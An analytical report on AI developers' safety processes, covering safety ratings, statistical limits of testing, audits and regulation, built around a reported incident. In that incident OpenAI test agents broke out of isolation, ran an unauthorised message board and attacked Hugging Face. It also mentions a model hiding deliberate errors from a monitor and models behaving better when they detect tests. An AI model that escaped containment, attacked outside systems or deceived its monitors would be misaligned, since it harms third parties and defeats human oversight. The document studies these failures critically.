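| OpenAI kept experiments under constant oversight, in California's summary | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests | Contradicted, if the summary is accurate |

The March claim about monitoring may have been true, but it gave outsiders little protection because the attack began in a type of work that the monitor did not cover. A reporter could have exposed this gap four months before the attack by asking OpenAI whether the same monitor ran during tests of dangerous abilities.

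OpenAI's statement of 21 July that it runs its tests in a "highly isolated environment" is harder to defend. Agents had already got out in May and July, and OpenAI staff had seen some of the earlier access. At best, the phrase described the environment's intended design.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the decision of 27 June broke a rule. OpenAI reports that responders investigated the alert and advised that the test could continue, but it does not quote a rule that required them to stop it. If no such rule existed, they could have followed the process and still let the danger continue. OpenAI's incident log entry would show which rule they applied and who made the decision.

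OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post published the same day it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as missing several signs and failing to act on them. "Should have" fits the record better, because a team had already noticed both the board and the internet access in May.

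OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had made the monitor better at catching this behaviour after studying the incident, so catching that incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. An alert might not have stopped the attack either, since staff received one on 27 June and left the test running.

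Soon after OpenAI introduced its new network controls, the misconfiguration of 20 September gave a research model limited internet access. Isolation had failed again, but OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in June, with an 11-day stop.

### How other developers disclosed their incidents

Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July, and the tests behind them dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public learned of the earliest test about three months after it took place. OpenAI looks much faster because it told the public ten days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face.

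That comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public in its own notice. The unauthorised message board is a fairer comparison, because no outsider had reported it. It began on 12 May and OpenAI described it publicly 12 weeks later, on 5 August, a delay close to Anthropic's.

Both companies also let outsiders examine their incidents. METR and Redwood had finished their work on the Hugging Face attack by late August, and METR was still looking into Anthropic's breaches in September. To compare these with Meta's admitted break-in, or with any incident at Google, a reader needs to know when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, when it told those affected, and who, if anyone, outside the company saw the logs.

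The date of discovery is the most informative of these and the easiest to leave out. A company that discloses an incident within a week of discovering it may have taken five months to discover it. Another may notice an incident immediately but sensibly spend three weeks helping the victim fix the vulnerability before telling anyone else.

### What an incident proves about a process

A company with a good safety process can still have a serious failure. Suppose a careful company averages one escape per 1,000 test runs and a careless company averages ten. If each does 100 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% for the careful company and 63% for the careless one, so an escape is fairly strong evidence of carelessness. If each does 1,000 runs, the chances rise to about 63% and almost 100%, so knowing that at least one escape occurred does little to distinguish them. OpenAI launched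 tens of thousands of agents, so the escape of some of them is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem.

The events between May and July are better evidence about OpenAI's safety processes, because a flaw that nobody knew about can defeat good defences once. It is harder to excuse that one team saw the message board in late May, yet the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI also resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. A safety process is supposed to prevent such failures to pass on information and act on it.

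Those failures look simpler in hindsight than they were. Staff may have received hundreds of similar alerts in June that turned out to be harmless, and stopping a test for each one would have been disruptive. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many such alerts there were and how often staff stopped a test because of one.

The same reasoning applies to Hugging Face. Its defences failed too, but it detected the intruder, repaired the damage and told the public three days after the attack ended. It also changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it responded too slowly over the weekend of the attack.

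Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because those that look harder find more. A company that has 20 incidents and notices 90% of them can report 18, while one that has 60 and notices 10% can report only 6, so the company with three times as many incidents would look safer. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, but ranking developers by that list could make those that monitor and publish most look less safe.

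Outsiders can partly correct for this by checking how many of the incidents they find were already known to the company. Suppose a company's list contains 18 incidents, and outside researchers independently find five, four of which are on the list. The company seems to have caught about 80% of incidents, which implies a total of 22 or 23. The true total is probably higher, because large incidents are easier for everyone to notice. The method works only if the company shows someone its full list before the researchers publish theirs.

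## Judging whether the processes are adequate

Even if OpenAI proved that it had met all eight requirements its framework set for GPT-6 Astra, those requirements might not be good enough. Whether a process is adequate depends on the standard used to judge it, and people who argue about AI companies often don't say which standard they are using.

### Five measures of adequacy

The easiest standard to apply is the company's own policy, but the company can change it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, gives xAI as an example. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

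A second possibility is to compare a company with its peers. METR lists nine elements that developers' policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. If one company has adopted a safeguard, its rivals can hardly claim that the safeguard is impossible. But if standards are low across the industry, even the most careful company's processes may be inadequate.

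The law provides a minimum. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it has the same weaknesses as those frameworks. The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies' practices fell below that standard, and its reviewers said companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

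Older dangerous industries set stricter standards. American and European aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new plane for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers measure how often its parts fail and analyse how those failures could combine. AI developers can't do this for a neural network, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

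Finally, a company or regulator could state how much risk is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, suggested in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable above one in 5,000 per year. SB 53 uses a similar number of casualties to define a catastrophic risk but sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. The companies don't set a limit either, and SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks it examined below 25% for defining the most risk the company would accept.

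The table applies each standard to OpenAI as of late 2026.

| Measure | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | The public can confirm one of eight requirements for Astra and sees no clear breach | Not shown to fail |
| Its peers | Second of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, second of twelve in SaferAI's | Better than most |
| The law | California has sued, but no court has ruled | Undecided |
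| Aviation and nuclear practice | 33% on SaferAI's criteria, which adapt methods from those industries | Falls well short |
| A stated tolerable risk | Its framework gives no maximum probability of severe harm | Nobody can tell |

OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that its safety policy is among the best in the industry, even if the same policy would be unacceptable in aviation.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

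For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies. The reviewers considered 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence went up to 3 June 2026.

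The table shows the overall results and two of the six domains, with SaferAI's scores for comparison.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | SaferAI's score for the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | 21% |
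| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | Not rated |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | Not rated |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Not rated |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences because the institute appears to round down. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage and a C in the table.

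Anthropic's safety framework received a B-, the highest mark in that domain. Reviewers praised its detailed definitions and its analysis of how harm could occur, but one said the company's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but received a D-, because reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams.

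In risk assessment, reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial for the flagship model the institute examined. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Reviewers also found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

### What shapes the grades

Reviewers could only grade what they could see, and companies controlled most of it. The institute admits it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company would therefore get a low grade if it kept good practices secret, and could get a high one by lying convincingly.

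The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five of the nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Answering helped a company because it gave reviewers evidence that was not public, such as details of whistleblowing policies, and because taking part was itself one of the 37 indicators. But a frank answer could also draw criticism that a silent company avoided. OpenAI was the only one to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, and reviewers criticised it because some of those tests finished only after broad internal use had begun.

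The reviewers had a lot of discretion because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute published average grades but kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a mixture of As and Fs.

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. These views influence what counts towards the grades, though they don't make the grades wrong. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence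 until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

Including existential safety has a larger effect. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover a company's strategy for existential risk, but considers it too important to leave out. Since the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, dropping this domain would raise Anthropic to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI to a C+. The top four companies would stay in the same order. The ranking of the leading companies is therefore more trustworthy than their grades, which depend heavily on how much danger the reviewers expect from future AI.

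Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that a handful of companies should not decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable defence of openness, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. And even if one customer adds good controls, others can still remove controls from their own copies of the model.

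The reviewers also could not consider the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's new monitoring or the arrival of embedded assessors, all of which came after 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns businesses that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use, and advises them to ask suppliers for current test results and incident procedures.

### How other ratings differ

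SaferAI assessed only what companies wrote in their frameworks. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI judged Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the score doesn't reflect the 2026 rewrite that removed the company's pledge to pause.

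A company that copied the best policy on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing new policies. But even that company would fall far short of the benchmark from older industries.

The gap between typical and best practice was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Lack of scientific knowledge is a poor excuse for this gap, because companies can borrow most governance methods from elsewhere. For example, chief risk officer is a familiar job at banks, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

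SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the institute's reviewers placed it well behind. SaferAI explains that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. Other ratings also cover research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company can score well under their method by defining a clear threshold and setting it much too high.

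Agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute's reviewers graded the safety frameworks themselves, but they used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third in SaferAI's rating. SaferAI disclosed this, but G42's score still deserves less weight.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about subjects including training data, computing power, risks and how their models are used. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

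A high transparency score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. DeepSeek scored 32 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Meta scored 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered safety more directly, gave DeepSeek an F and Meta a D+.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Stricter indicators account for part of the 17-point drop. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once provided, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

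Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the rankings. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If this is right, the reputational pressure that the Future of Life Institute hopes to create may improve the worst companies without making any company excellent.

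### What 300 clean tests prove

Ratings mostly examine policies and disclosures, but a company may prefer to defend its process with test results. Suppose testers make 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. A model that fails to refuse 1% of such requests would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can only rule out failure rates above roughly 1%.

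A quick way to find this limit is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure. If people made a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers reworded each of ten requests 30 times, they would have 300 results but perhaps little more information than ten trials would give. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

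The trials also have to resemble real use. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random and may try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, even three million trials without a failure may be weak evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

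Retesting can also let a model pass by luck. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and releases the first to pass all 300 trials. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. Outsiders should therefore ask how many versions the company tested, as well as how the released one scored.

In the company's favour, other safeguards may still stop a harmful answer. If a monitor catches 99% of the model's failures, a 1% failure rate becomes 0.01%. OpenAI can make a similar argument about the jailbreaks that Astra did not refuse. But the same trick might get past both the model and the monitor, especially if the company built one from the other, so multiplying the two failure rates can make the system look much safer than it is.

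### The case that the processes are serious and improving

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company's safety policy changed what it did. The policy pushed Anthropic to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, which showed that such protections were feasible. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one.

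Later events add to this case. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and Anthropic delayed its next frontier model. A company that saw safety only as publicity probably would not have accepted these delays.

The main reply is that companies have improved their methods while weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's rewritten policy left "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He objected that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for its decisions but judges those arguments itself.

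Anthropic could answer that a safeguard in use protects people better than a promise about the future. This is usually true, but less so when the company is in a close race with a competitor.

Safeguards may improve too slowly to keep up with the danger. If a company halved the rate at which its AI agents do something dangerous, but customers gave them five times as many tasks, the number of dangerous actions would still rise to two and a half times what it was. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the leading companies take safety seriously, but it doesn't show that their safeguards are improving faster than the danger is growing.

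### The case for outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, calls for outsiders to audit developers' safety claims. SaferAI's researchers say that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell a company that is careful in practice despite a poor written policy from one that ignores an excellent policy.

The examinations so far support this view. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR publicly disagreed with one of Anthropic's judgements about its models. In both cases the public learned something it could not have found in a system card.

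One objection to outside audits is that there are too few qualified auditors, and one who is rushed or dependent on the company could approve a bad process. This is a good reason to start with narrow audits and publish their limits, but a weaker reason to rely on the company's word, since the company has an even stronger conflict of interest.

A more serious objection is that audits supply information, but companies don't always act on the information they have. OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents had reached the internet, yet the attack on Hugging Face still happened in July. An auditor might have made the warning harder to ignore, but only if somebody had a duty to act on it. The case for audits is strong, but they need good standards and someone required to respond to the findings.

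### The case that no present process is adequate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" and said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself.

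SaferAI's researchers make their strongest argument when they compare AI with industries that became safe by learning from accidents. They argue that AI companies may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be global or irreversible, abilities can grow quickly and unpredictably, and a model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers. The last danger is plausible, given how well Astra hid deliberate errors from OpenAI's monitor.

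Three years without an AI catastrophe would be only three clean trials, which by the same arithmetic as before could not rule out even a 60% yearly chance of one. Developers therefore can't show that the risk is low just by replying that no catastrophe has happened. Three clean years wouldn't show that the risk is anywhere near 60% either, so both sides need arguments about how AI systems work and how fast they are changing.

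Whether a safety process is adequate depends on the model. A process could be good enough for a small chatbot but far too weak for an AI system that designs its own successor. Existing processes have also been of some use. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits. Russell and Krueger's claim is therefore more convincing about the systems companies hope to build than about every model on sale today.

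People also disagree about what a company should do if its process is inadequate. According to GovAI, Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge mainly by citing a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what all frontier developers do. However, no company would pause if they all made this argument.

A coordinated pause would avoid this problem, and Krueger welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards one. But the Future of Life Institute noted in July that the executives' proposals required companies in several countries to stop at the same time. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

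### The case against binding rules

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI regulation would mainly protect large companies from competition from start-ups and open-source developers. He thought existing laws could deal with most criminal uses of AI, and that slowing American companies could help China take the lead. His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, so he has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. President Trump took a similar approach to enforcement, describing the White House Accord as "self-policing".

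The best evidence for this position is that safety methods go out of date quickly. OpenAI had to retire a biology test partly because some unfinished models found a clue to the answers in the software. A law requiring that specific test could have kept companies running it long after it stopped being useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that making a model safer can make it less accurate, and that no framework exists for weighing such trade-offs. A rigid rule could therefore impose a bad trade-off on everyone.

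Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by requiring a company to test for a danger without specifying which test to use, and by exempting small developers. SB 53 already exempts small developers from most of its duties.

Self-policing also has a poor record where safety conflicts with competition. The four companies weakened their pause pledges voluntarily. Self-policing also lets a company accept risks on behalf of other people, as well as risks to its own business. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the tests that led to the attack on its systems.

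OpenAI and Dario Amodei have both called for stronger rules, and Amodei wants a regulator to be able to block training as well as release. Andreessen would probably see these calls as confirmation that large companies want protection from competitors. That is possible, but such a regulator could also stop the most valuable project at Amodei's own company.

So far, the transparency laws don't seem to have halted frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several frontier models since SB 53 took effect. This is evidence against the fear that any binding rule would stop development. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a licensing system in which a regulator could refuse permission to train a model, because no American developer has had to work under one.
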